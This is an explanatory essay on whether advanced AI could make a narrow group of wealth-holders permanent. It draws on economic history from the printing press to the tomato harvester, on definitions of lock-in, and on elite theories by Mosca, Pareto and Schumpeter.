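# AI, economic concentration and whether a narrow group of beneficiaries could become permanent

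## Concentration, turnover and lock-in

Economic concentration is the degree to which a small part of a population holds a society's wealth, income or control over production. Powerful new technologies, and the laws and markets around them, have often enriched a small group first, but the members of that group have changed over time. Factory owners overtook landowners in nineteenth-century Britain, and newer fortunes later overtook old ones. Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that advanced AI could end this turnover. They argue that if machines come to do all paid work, whoever owns the machines at that point may remain the richest, and so may their heirs. Critics dispute several steps in this argument, and some expect AI to displace today's rich along with everyone else.

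Discussions of the subject tend to confuse three quantities. Concentration is the share a small group holds at one moment. Turnover is how fast other people replace its members. Breadth is how many people gain at all, rich or not.

### Two imaginary countries

In two hypothetical countries of a hundred families each, the richest family always holds 40% of the wealth and the other ninety-nine share the rest equally. In the static country, the same family holds the 40% for a whole century. In the changing country, a different family holds it in each of the century's four generations. The distribution of wealth in any year would be the same in both countries.

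Averaged over the century, the two countries differ less than one might expect. The top family in the static country averages 40% of the wealth, while each of the four lucky families in the changing country averages a little over 10%. The other ninety-six never reach the top and hold about 0.6% each throughout, the same as an ordinary family in the static country. Complete turnover in every generation gives them only a chance of being among the four. They would benefit from broadly shared growth. If total wealth triples in both countries and the shares stay the same, every family has three times as much, although neither concentration nor turnover has changed.

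In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) similarly compared two societies with the same spread of annual incomes and judged the one where families keep their places to be more unequal. He also expected competitive markets to replace rigid inequality with the mobile kind. Recent American history fits that expectation badly. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) find that roughly 30% of Americans in the top tenth by total income are now in the top tenth for both pay and income from capital. That share has grown since the early 1980s, as income inequality has risen and mobility between generations has fallen. This correlation doesn't establish which causes which, but it shows that concentration can rise while turnover falls.

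In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) worries about a future in which AI's benefits are widely shared but the people at the top never change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any task a person can. L Rudolf L grants that such a world might end poverty. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double about sixteen times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months. But L Rudolf L argues that society could still become "permanently static", with a ruling caste that nobody can join. Some commenters replied that relative position matters much less if everyone's material needs are met. This disagreement is about values, so measuring wealth will not resolve it.

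Most published figures measure only concentration. The *World Inequality Report 2026*, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*, puts the richest 0.001%'s share of world wealth at almost 4% in 1995 and more than 6% now. These figures would be the same even if everyone in that group in 1995 had since dropped out of it, so measuring turnover requires following named people or families over time.

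### Labour, capital and the Gini coefficient

Labour is human work, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is everything productive other than human work, such as machines, buildings, software and AI systems. In everyday speech "capital" often just means money, and L Rudolf L had to add a note to an essay because readers read the word that way.

A country's income is divided between workers, who receive wages (the labour share), and owners of capital, who receive interest, profit and rent (the capital share). In developed countries the capital share has ranged between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after automation. The larger the capital share, the more narrow ownership of capital matters for incomes. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which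 hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income.

To sum up inequality in one number, economists use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Our World in Data, in *Measuring inequality*, explains it with a graph. Line people up from poorest to richest, and plot what share of all income the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on receive between them. Under perfect equality the plot is a straight diagonal line. In any real country it sags below the diagonal, and economists call the sagging line the Lorenz curve. If A is the area between the diagonal and the curve, and B is the area beneath the curve, then

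Gini = A / (A + B).

The same calculation works for wealth. In the two imaginary countries, the curve runs straight to the point where 99% of families hold 60% of the wealth, then rises steeply to 100%. A is therefore 0.195 and B is 0.305. The Gini coefficient is 0.39 every year in both the static country and the changing one, so it does not measure turnover.

Trammell and Patel give the actual American Gini coefficients as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is far above 0.39 partly because ordinary Americans do not share the remainder equally. About a quarter of them own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, and its Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

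### What "lock-in" means

Researchers who study whether a state of society could become permanent usually speak of lock-in. The most careful definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). Under this definition, an important feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards, with only "a much smaller set of possibilities" keeping a non-trivial probability. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event. The probabilities are meant to be those of an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours but still could not predict, say, the weather or the DNA of people not yet born.

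Suppose an observer in 2030 would give the descendants of ten thousand families a real chance of topping the wealth ranking in 2200, but by 2050 would give only fifty families that chance. Lock-in has happened between those dates, even if the fifty families keep changing places in the ranking.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), had defined lock-in differently, as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who is able to make the change, which is hard to answer if, for instance, the world contains AI systems built to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to arguments.

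In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows but still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests there is no way out, whereas the cases he worries about most are ones in which powerful people could change society but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists does not work well either. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, which is not a fixed state. Or the United States, rather than China, might become the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives, and this might shape everything that followed even if the country's form of government later changed beyond recognition. There is also no clear line at which a reduction in uncertainty becomes "significant". MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily not have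 occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

Both works consider periods of millions of years and focus mostly on values. MacAskill thinks it matters much more which values persist than whether a particular person or regime does. A favoured group that lasted only three centuries would still be effectively permanent for the people living under it. The definition by Finnveden and colleagues can be applied to that shorter period if one specifies which feature is supposed to stay fixed, and there are at least three candidates for that feature.

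Lock-in can mean that the same families or their heirs stay at the top, or that the unequal structure lasts while people move through it. Britain in the middle of the nineteenth century was for a while an example of the second kind. Industrial capitalists were displacing landowners, and in 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the grain tariffs that had protected landowners' incomes. Yet the top 1% still owned around 60% of the country's wealth, according to a figure from Milanović cited in ProMarket's *How income inequality today differs from the past* (2025). Globally, the pattern has lasted longer. Since 1820 the top tenth has always taken more than half of the world's income, and the bottom half has never had more than 15%, according to Storyboard18's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*.

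The rules about who may own what, who may inherit it and who votes may also become fixed. Permanent rules need not keep the same people rich or powerful. An unrepealable tax that broke up every large inheritance would lock in turnover, while permanent legal protection for family trusts that stop heirs from spending the principal would tend to keep wealth in the same families. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have institutions that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting. MacAskill expects that AI systems could one day enforce a constitution indefinitely, which would make the choice of rules matter more than it ever has.

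### The "permanent underclass" and the argument behind it

In 2025 and 2026 the question reached the public in a rougher form, as fear of a "permanent underclass". Kyle Chayka, in *The New Yorker*, treated the phrase as an online joke that expressed a sincere fear. Jasmine Sun described the theory behind it in her 2026 *New York Times* essay *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass*. It holds that people have a short time left to build wealth, and that once machines can replace human labour everyone will be "frozen in their current class positions". She added that most economists and AI experts do not expect this. But in polling that the Democratic strategist David Shor presented in San Francisco in February 2026, 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers, and 72% were concerned that AI drives down wages for people like them.

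The phrase combines several claims. "Frozen" concerns turnover, while Sun's image of people living on "welfare scraps" concerns breadth. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟* ("Will AI contribute to the emergence of a new 'social class'?"), proposed a stricter test, under which an underclass is permanent only when children inherit their parents' loss of income and skill. City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, objected to the whole idea in *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026). It recalled that in the 1980s "underclass" meant poor people who lived on benefits though able to work, amid crime and drug abuse, and argued that a large basic income funded by taxing AI would bring that group back.

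The argument that AI could make a narrow group of beneficiaries permanent has five steps: AI replaces human labour, income moves from workers to owners, ownership narrows, political checks on the owners weaken, and the events that used to bring new people to the top stop happening. Each step can hold or fail separately, and people who discuss the argument mostly accept some steps and reject others. Trammell and Patel, for example, think that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will end up with the people who are richest at the time of full automation, or with their heirs. But they also think that democracy could survive the change, and that while it does, redistribution should get easier, since the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work.

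City Journal rejects the first step of the argument. It argues that human wants are endless, so workers displaced by machines will find other things to do, as they did after earlier inventions. Al Bayan noted that up to early August 2026 the United States had seen no general jump in unemployment that could be clearly attributed to AI. This is decent evidence about the AI of 2026, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do every job, which is the case the argument depends on.

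Even if AI replaces a great deal of labour, income may not shift from workers to owners of capital. If production still needs people for some important tasks, their work could become scarcer and better paid, and the labour share could rise. Ownership could become more concentrated even without automation, because the rich save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns. It could also remain widespread after full automation if governments handed out shares. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes income from control: a basic income gives citizens money, while shares in companies give them dividends and votes.

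Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, Trammell and Ho write, perhaps partly because employers needed literate city workers, who could organise strikes. If employers no longer need workers, workers may lose that leverage. But Trammell and Ho say this view may be "too fatalistic", since every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour the market does not value highly. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, adds that the supposed underclass can still vote, and that the American government could tax AI companies, seize them or shut them down. He fears instead for countries that have no such companies to tax. Voters who want to use their leverage would have to do so before they lose it.

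Founders have often made new fortunes by taking business from older firms. Trammell and Patel call this "wealth churn" and expect it to vanish once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. Several people think this underestimates how disruptive technology is. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay observed that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists had all believed their systems were unchangeable. In China the commentary account 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is circulating in Silicon Valley"), argued that AI is destroying the advantages of today's elites, such as privileged information and organisational size. Its example is Chegg, a homework-help company that has lost more than 99.5% of its peak market value. Chegg's collapse is good evidence that AI can ruin an established firm, but people were still founding and running the challengers,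 and Trammell and Patel are writing about a time when they no longer do.

Because the steps are separate, each can be likely while the whole chain is unlikely. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about 17% of the time. Some of the steps could still change a great deal without the others. If AI replaced labour and income went to owners, but voters kept control of taxation, ownership might be extremely narrow while living standards were high for everyone. If political checks failed but new technology kept displacing leading companies, the result would be closer to the changing country, with different people in control each generation and very little say for anyone else.

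## How past technologies came to favour some groups over others

Bargaining over the money that a better method saves usually determines a new technology's favoured group, meaning the people whom the technology and the economic arrangements around it mostly serve. Inventors and investors rarely set out to make a technology serve one class of people.

Suppose ten weavers in a town each make one piece of cloth a day. A piece sells for 20 pence, the yarn in it costs 10, and the weaver earns the other 10. Then somebody installs a power loom that lets one operator make all ten pieces. The cloth still sells for 200 pence a day and the yarn costs 100, but the loom's owner pays only one wage of 10 pence, which leaves the owner 90 pence a day that the other nine weavers used to earn.

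Who gets the 90 pence depends on several things. If the loom costs more than a weaver could save or borrow, only people who already have money can buy one, and they keep the 90 pence for as long as few others do the same. If the loom has to stand beside the town's only fast stream, the owner of the stream can raise the rent until it takes up most of the gain. The operator is unlikely to get a share, because nine unemployed weavers would do the same job for 10 pence or less. If many people buy looms and compete, the price of cloth falls towards 11 pence plus the cost of the machine, and the gain passes to everyone who buys cloth. The loom owners then have a reason to ask the town council for a licence that keeps new looms out, which would give their temporary advantage legal protection.

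### The printing press

Monasteries and other church institutions had long made many of Europe's books, though by the thirteenth century commercial scribes in university towns also made them. Johannes Gutenberg, who introduced printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, had to pay for type, presses, paper and months of wages before he could sell any Bibles. Johann Fust, a Mainz financier, lent him 1,600 guilders, then sued him in 1455 and won. Fust went on to run a printing business with Peter Schöffer, who had worked for Gutenberg.

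The church ordered indulgences in large numbers from early printers, but merchants had the credit to pay for a whole edition and the trading routes to sell it, so printing moved towards commercial cities. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar estimated in 2011 that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 percentage points more over the following century than similar cities without one. The cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand, and distance from Mainz helps predict which cities got a press early, so printing probably caused part of the difference.

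Early winners also tried to shape the rules in their favour. In 1469 Venice gave the printer Johann of Speyer a five-year monopoly on printing in the city. The monopoly lapsed when he died within months, and Venice became one of Europe's main printing centres. In England the crown chartered the Stationers' Company, a London guild, in 1557 and reserved nearly all printing for its members, who searched out and seized the work of rivals. That system remained in place, with interruptions, until Parliament let the licensing law expire in 1695, after which printers spread to provincial towns. The London privilege lasted over a century, although the technology was much the same as in Venice.

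### Factory machinery

Cotton machinery first enriched handloom weavers and then ruined them. Mechanised spinning made yarn cheap, which gave the weavers more work than they could do. Their weekly money wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, according to figures in the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Mill owners then adopted the power loom, and by 1830 the wage was back at 75 pence. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers, according to the MIT Stone Center (2026).

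At the top of society, the gains moved from landowners to owners of industrial and commercial capital. The evidence comes partly from social tables, which contemporaries drew up to show the number of households in each class and their incomes. The economic historian Robert Allen (2017) revised five of these tables for England and Wales in *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution*. The landed classes' farm rents fell from 16% of national income in 1688 to 5% in 1867, while capital's share of all income rose from 18.8% to 38.6%.

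Landowners stayed rich. Allen measures living standards in "baskets", each holding a year's bare necessities for one person, mostly oatmeal. The landed classes could afford about 30 baskets a head in 1688 and about 50 from 1800 onwards, excluding their urban property. By 1867 the bourgeoisie, which includes bankers, merchants and large employers, had drawn level with them. Workers could afford 4.39 baskets a head in 1798 and 4.37 in 1846, although the average for the whole population rose by 21% over that period. By 1867 workers could afford 6.21.

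### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) takes its title from Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. Allen uses the term for the decades in which output rose and wages lagged. Using the standard estimates of the time, he found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The profit rate rose from roughly 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

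To explain the two phases, Allen built a model in which output depends on labour, capital and land, and only property owners save, as household budgets of the period suggest. In the model, capitalists save about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents. He estimated that firms could hardly substitute capital for labour, so a more productive workforce needed more mills, houses and roads. While these were scarce, their owners earned high profits. They invested part of the profits, and around the middle of the century the capital stock caught up with the new technology. From then on, wages rose along with output.

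Allen then ran the model with parts of history removed. Without faster technical progress, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. The model reproduces the timing of the pause even though Allen fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. This is good evidence for the model, but a model that fits one country's history could still be wrong about the causes.

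There is also disagreement about the facts. The economic historian Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster than Allen allows, and Allen replies that even Clark's price index shows a pause. Crafts accepts Allen's wage data but objects to two other steps. He recalculates the 46% rise in output per worker as 39%. He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to work out the labour share, which is

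labour share = (w / p) / (Y / L),

where w is the money wage, p the price of what the country produces, Y real output and L the number of workers. Allen had to use the cost of what workers bought, because no annual index of output prices existed at the time. The difference matters because British cotton goods, many of them exports, were becoming much cheaper. A mill worker whose money wage stayed the same could buy hardly any more food, yet that wage was a growing share of what the worker's cloth sold for.

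The fall in the labour share disappears when output prices are used. The table gives both sets of estimates as percentages of national income. Crafts starts from Allen's figures for 1800, and both use the same estimates for land.

| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Capital, Allen | Capital, Crafts | Land, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 18.3 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
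| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 | 8.5 |

Crafts calls the result a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche", the old rich and the new. Allen's later social tables are closer to this view than his 2009 estimates, since they show capital gaining mainly at the expense of land and only a little at the expense of labour. On Crafts's figures, workers' living standards still lagged behind output. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 44% and the purchasing power of earnings by 27%. Part of the difference went to foreigners. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by about 44% between 1801 and 1840, so people abroad benefited from Lancashire's productivity through cheaper cloth.

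### Railways

High start-up costs did not ensure that shareholders kept most of the gains from railways. A railway costs far more to start than a printing shop or a mill, and a rival can seldom afford to lay a second line along the same route. Yet many British shareholders lost heavily when the boom of the 1840s collapsed, partly because companies had built too many lines too close together, while passengers and shippers went on using the tracks.

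Much of the remaining gain went to people who owned something that railways made more valuable. A farmer who could send wheat to Chicago cheaply kept more of the Chicago price. Land beside the line was limited, so buyers bid up the price of farms until it reflected the saving, and tenants who arrived later paid for cheap transport through their rent. The economists Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated in 2016 that American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60% less without railways. Congress had used this effect to pay for construction. Between 1850 and 1871 it granted railway companies well over 100 million acres, so they also owned land that railways made more valuable.

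How widely railway users benefited depended on competition and law. Where only one railway served a district, it could charge farmers more for a short haul than for a longer one between cities with several lines. In the United States, farmers' organisations won state limits on rates in the 1870s, and Congress began to regulate interstate railways in 1887. In Britain, an 1844 act required railway companies to run at least one train a day with covered carriages and fares of no more than a penny a mile.

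### The tomato harvester

In California, the mechanical tomato harvester came to favour large growers within a decade. University of California researchers had been developing it since the late 1940s, along with tomatoes tough enough to survive it. The machine cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose, replacing most hand pickers. In 1963 about 60 machines picked roughly 1% of the state's industrial tomatoes, and by 1968 more than 1,450 machines picked 95% (de la Peña, 2013). The price of a harvester reached $200,000, which only large farms could recover. Production also moved from small fields around Sacramento to the flat, irrigated land near Fresno.

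*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) made the mechanical tomato harvester famous. By Winner's count, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the total crop increased. He also cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Pickers had little power to prevent this. Congress had let the Bracero programme, which brought in Mexican farm workers, expire at the end of 1964. Scarcer labour might have raised pickers' wages, but growers bought machines instead.

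Winner argues that researchers and growers kept choosing what looked efficient, without plotting against small farmers, and that a machine of this size and price was compatible only with large farms. Once growers had bought machines and rearranged their fields, those choices became hard to undo. His argument partly depends on whether anyone could have built a cheaper harvester for small fields that was still competitive on cost, which is an open question. Farms were also getting bigger elsewhere in American agriculture, so the harvester may not account for the whole drop from 4,000 to 600 growers.

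The agricultural economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated in 1970 that the harvester's gains would have left society ahead even after compensating the displaced workers, but the pickers never received compensation. Some farmers found another way to earn a living. *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), an account of the machine by The Henry Ford museum, describes a countermovement of small growers and local food advocates. The writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, applies Winner's argument to AI and stresses that the harvester concentrated farming because it worked well. Butterick has a stake in the debate because he represents plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI, but his point about the harvester seems right.

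### Did workers' power spread the gains?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give the best-known general account of such cases in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue against the belief, which they call the productivity bandwagon, that higher output per worker raises wages more or less automatically. Wages depend on how much employers want one more worker. A factory that maintains production with a tenth of its staff has ten times the output per worker, but it has no reason to hire.

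Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from new technology only when two conditions hold. The first, set out in their 2024 paper *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, is that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for people or enough extra hiring in related industries. The second is that workers can push for their share. In their book *Power and Progress*, they argue that neither condition is a matter of luck, because people with power choose which machines to develop. They contrast early industrial Britain, where most workers had no vote and unions had little legal protection, with the later nineteenth century, when railways and engineering created new kinds of jobs and workers gained votes and stronger unions. Their other main example of shared gains is the decades after the Second World War, when unions were strong and wages rose broadly. Since 1980,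 automation has lowered real wages for the workers it affected, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of their work.

Some owners have chosen machines to gain power over their workers. Winner describes how Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in a Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s during a fight with the skilled moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time the union had been broken.

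Allen's work seriously challenges the emphasis on workers' power, although he didn't write it as a reply. His model contains no unions, votes or factory laws, yet wages still recover when the stock of capital catches up. The dates fit this reasonably well, since workers' purchasing power rose by 42% between 1846 and 1867, but Parliament extended the vote to many urban working men only in 1867 and gave unions firm legal status in 1871. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that workers had been organising and protesting for decades before either law. They can also point out that after 1860 real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%. Workers' power may explain why wages grew faster than output better than it explains why wages began to recover, though cheap American grain is another possible explanation for the faster growth.

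Other economists doubt that politics was needed much. Deirdre McCloskey attributes the enormous rise in the incomes of the poor since 1800 mostly to the freedom to innovate and compete, and little of it to unions and regulation. Steering technology also requires someone to know in advance which machines will help workers. In 1780 nobody could easily have predicted that spinning machines would make weavers prosperous and that power looms would then ruin them.

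Higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen divides four centuries of British and American history into phases and finds that output per worker grew in all of them, but the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 and again after 1970.

### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus studied how the value of innovations is divided between innovating firms and their customers. In a 2004 study of American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations as "Schumpeterian profits", the profits firms earn from their own innovations. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), extended the analysis to major industries and again found the fraction to be minuscule.

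Nordhaus inferred how much innovators gain from their inventions by looking at prices and profits. If an invention cuts the cost of a product by $10 and the firm cuts its price by $9, customers get $9 and the firm keeps $1. Across the whole economy, productivity growth should therefore show up partly in lower prices and partly in higher profits. He used the proportions to estimate that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that this advantage shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy or improve on the innovation.

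Those two numbers produce the 2.2%. Take an innovation worth $100 a year to society for ever. The innovator receives $7 in the first year, about $5.60 in the next, and so on. To compare the two streams, one has to discount future money, because a dollar later is worth less than a dollar now. At a net discount rate of about 9% a year,

innovator's gain = 7 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ $24

society's gain = 100 / 0.09 ≈ $1,111

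and 24 is about 2.2% of 1,111. If rivals could never catch up, the innovator would keep the full 7%, so imitation takes away roughly two-thirds of what the innovator would otherwise keep.

This is strong evidence against the idea that innovators usually keep most of what they create, but 2.2% of an enormous gain can still make a few people extremely rich. The estimate also covers only the split between innovating firms and their customers. Customers gain roughly in proportion to what they spend, so rich households gain more. The 2.2% does not include the rent a landowner collects after a railway arrives, and it is not reduced by the wages that weavers or tomato pickers lose. The gains can therefore go to a narrow group even when innovators keep a very small share.

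### When gains spread

Buyers have usually gained first, because competition lowers prices even when workers have little bargaining power. Workers gained more slowly, and mainly where the new method increased demand for their labour. Cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and the mid-century build-up of capital raised it for British workers in general, but the power loom and the harvester reduced it for the people they replaced. Owners of assets in fixed supply, such as land, did well in either case, because competitors could not make more of those assets. Governments could spread the gains through railway regulation, or restrict them through charters like the one granted to the Stationers' Company.

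The recovery Allen describes depended on property owners needing workers. Once there were enough mills, houses and railways, owners had to compete for workers to use them, and wages rose. If machines could do all the work, that competition would stop. Firms might still compete for customers, which explains Nordhaus's estimate, but cheaper goods are of limited use to people who have neither wages nor property. The owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land or energy, could also take much of the gain.

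## Why the people at the top change

By 1867 Britain's bourgeoisie had caught up with its landowners, who were still rich and still owned their land. Nobody had planned the change, which took nearly two centuries. Between the 1890s and the 1940s, several social theorists tried to explain why elites get replaced, and their answers bear on whether that could ever stop. If every elite eventually decays, a group that owned advanced AI would too, but if elites fall only because of particular events, such a group could last as long as those events did not happen.

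### Rule by minorities

The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca argued in *The Ruling Class* (1896) that every society has a small class that rules and a large class that obeys, however democratic its constitution. He thought the small class rules because it is organised. A hundred people who act together can deal with a thousand uncoordinated people one at a time, and the larger a society grows, the harder it is for the majority to organise.

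Mosca therefore expected power to stay concentrated forever, but he did not expect the same people to hold it. Rulers try to pass their positions to their children, so a ruling class tends to become hereditary in practice even where the law opens every office to everyone. But when a society's needs change and a new source of wealth or kind of knowledge becomes important, the people who control it push their way into the ruling class. The class may survive if it admits them gradually, but it may fall if it shuts them out.

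A large society that went a long time without a ruling minority would be evidence against Mosca's claim. Classical Athens is a possible example because it filled most of its offices by lot for one-year terms, though only adult male citizens took part. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in 1958 that nearly every government has a minority in office, so Mosca's claim means little unless the same minority keeps winning when others disagree. Dahl then studied New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different people led on schools, redevelopment and party nominations. Critics replied that powerful people can keep a question from reaching a vote, which Dahl's method would miss.

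### Pareto's circulation of elites

The economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto agreed that minorities always rule, but he paid more attention to how one minority replaces another. In his *Treatise on General Sociology* (published in Italian in 1916), he proposed giving everyone a mark out of ten for success in their own activity, whatever its morality, so that a thief who never gets caught scores highly. The people with the highest marks are the elite, and some of them govern. Pareto treated everybody else mainly as a source of recruits for the governing elite (New Statesman, 2017).

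Some talented children are born into poor families, and some incapable ones into ruling families. If the talented can rise and the incapable sink, the governing elite stays competent. Pareto called this movement the circulation of elites. If something blocks it, incapable people accumulate at the top and capable people at the bottom until a revolution replaces the rulers. The new rulers are another elite, even if they promised equality.

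Pareto also thought that elites who seize power by force learn to keep it by cunning and by admitting ambitious outsiders, according to P2P Foundation's *Pareto's Theory on Cycles of Elite Succession*. In his account, they eventually become unwilling to use force at all, and a more ruthless group overthrows them. Aristocracies have defended themselves with heredity, nepotism, educational privilege and the co-opting of outsiders, but Pareto thought none of these defences worked in the long run.

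An elite that lasted indefinitely without renewing itself would refute Pareto. In practice his theory is hard to test, because it is easy to call an elite decadent after it has fallen. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) calls the contemporary United States a "disturbingly neat fit" for his model, but writers in many countries and periods have thought the same about their own rulers. A proper test would have to measure decay before the fall, and Pareto offered no good way to do that.

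About concentration he made a much more precise claim. In the 1890s he collected tax records from several countries and cities and found that the number of people N with an income above x followed roughly the same formula everywhere:

N = A / x^α

Here A depends on the size of the population, and α was usually close to 1.5. A lower α means a more unequal distribution. If the formula holds for the whole population, the richest fraction p of people receive a share of all income equal to

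share = p^(1 − 1/α).

If α is 1.5, the richest 1% receive about 21.5% of income (0.01 to the power of one-third). If α is 2, they receive 10%. Pareto inferred from the stability of α that the shape of the distribution hardly depends on a country's institutions. Later data contradict this, because the share of the top 1% has changed a great deal in the past century.

### Schumpeter's hotel

In *The Theory of Economic Development*, first published in German in 1911, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter compared the upper strata of society to hotels that are always full, but of people "who are forever changing". He used the hotel comparison again in a 1927 essay on social classes and added a comparison to an omnibus.

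Schumpeter's explanation starts with the entrepreneur, by which he meant someone who introduces a new product, method, market or the like. At first the entrepreneur has no competitors and can charge more than the product costs to make. Schumpeter thought most fortunes came from these temporary profits. Rivals then copy the innovation, the price falls and the profit disappears. The founder's family still owns the business, but the heirs usually run it along traditional lines until a newer entrepreneur ruins it. Schumpeter quoted an American saying, "three generations from overalls to overalls", but admitted that researchers had hardly investigated whether it was true.

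In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950), Joseph Schumpeter called the process by which new products and methods displace old ones creative destruction. Small shopkeepers may agree never to undercut one another, but that does not protect them from the department store or the mail-order house. Such competition threatens a firm's existence, not just its profit margin, and even the possibility of it disciplines firms that seem to have no rivals.

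Schumpeter's account allows for some fortunes that last. He imagined a planter who switches from sugar cane to cotton while cotton is unusually profitable. Competition soon removes the entrepreneurial profit, but if the new crop has made good cotton land more valuable, the planter keeps collecting a higher rent without further effort. The founder of a monopoly that is safe from outside competition also keeps earning. Both own something that rivals cannot reproduce, as did the landowners beside American railways. Schumpeter treated these cases as exceptions, but an economy in which such assets produced most income would have an elite that changed much more slowly than the one he described.

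Schumpeter compared the upper class to a hotel whose guests keep changing, and the guests are families. Foster (1984) explains in *The Political Economy of Joseph Schumpeter* that classes consist of families who marry one another, and that a family's rank slowly follows the importance of what its members do. Medieval nobles held their position because they fought on horseback. Once rulers had hired armies, society no longer needed the nobles as fighters, and the bourgeoisie replaced them. The sociologist Daniel Bell likewise wrote in *The Break-Up of Family Capitalism* (1957) that the rise and fall of classes in the West is the rise and fall of families.

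Schumpeter's theory predicts high turnover in the top group but gives little indication of how large the group's share will be. It would count against the theory if rich families stayed rich for many generations without innovating, or if the profits from new industries went mainly to people who were already rich.

Marxists have long argued that innovators rarely come from outside the capitalist class. Foster's reason is that a new venture needs capital, and most capital belongs to people who are already rich. Schumpeter thought credit removed this obstacle, because banks create money and lend it to people with plans, so an entrepreneur needs to contribute only determination. Who is right depends partly on how easily a person without property can raise money, which varies by period and industry.

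The economist Branko Milanović makes a different objection to the hotel image in *The Schumpeter hotel* (2016). Americans long used a version of the image to excuse their country's inequality, arguing that the poor or their children could move upstairs. But the economist Miles Corak and others found that countries with more unequal incomes also have less mobility between generations, and that the United States is no exception. This is good evidence against the idea that a country must accept high inequality to have high mobility. It is weaker evidence about Schumpeter's own claim, because it covers the whole population, and he was writing about who occupies the top floor. The few studies that follow named families over centuries test his claim more directly.

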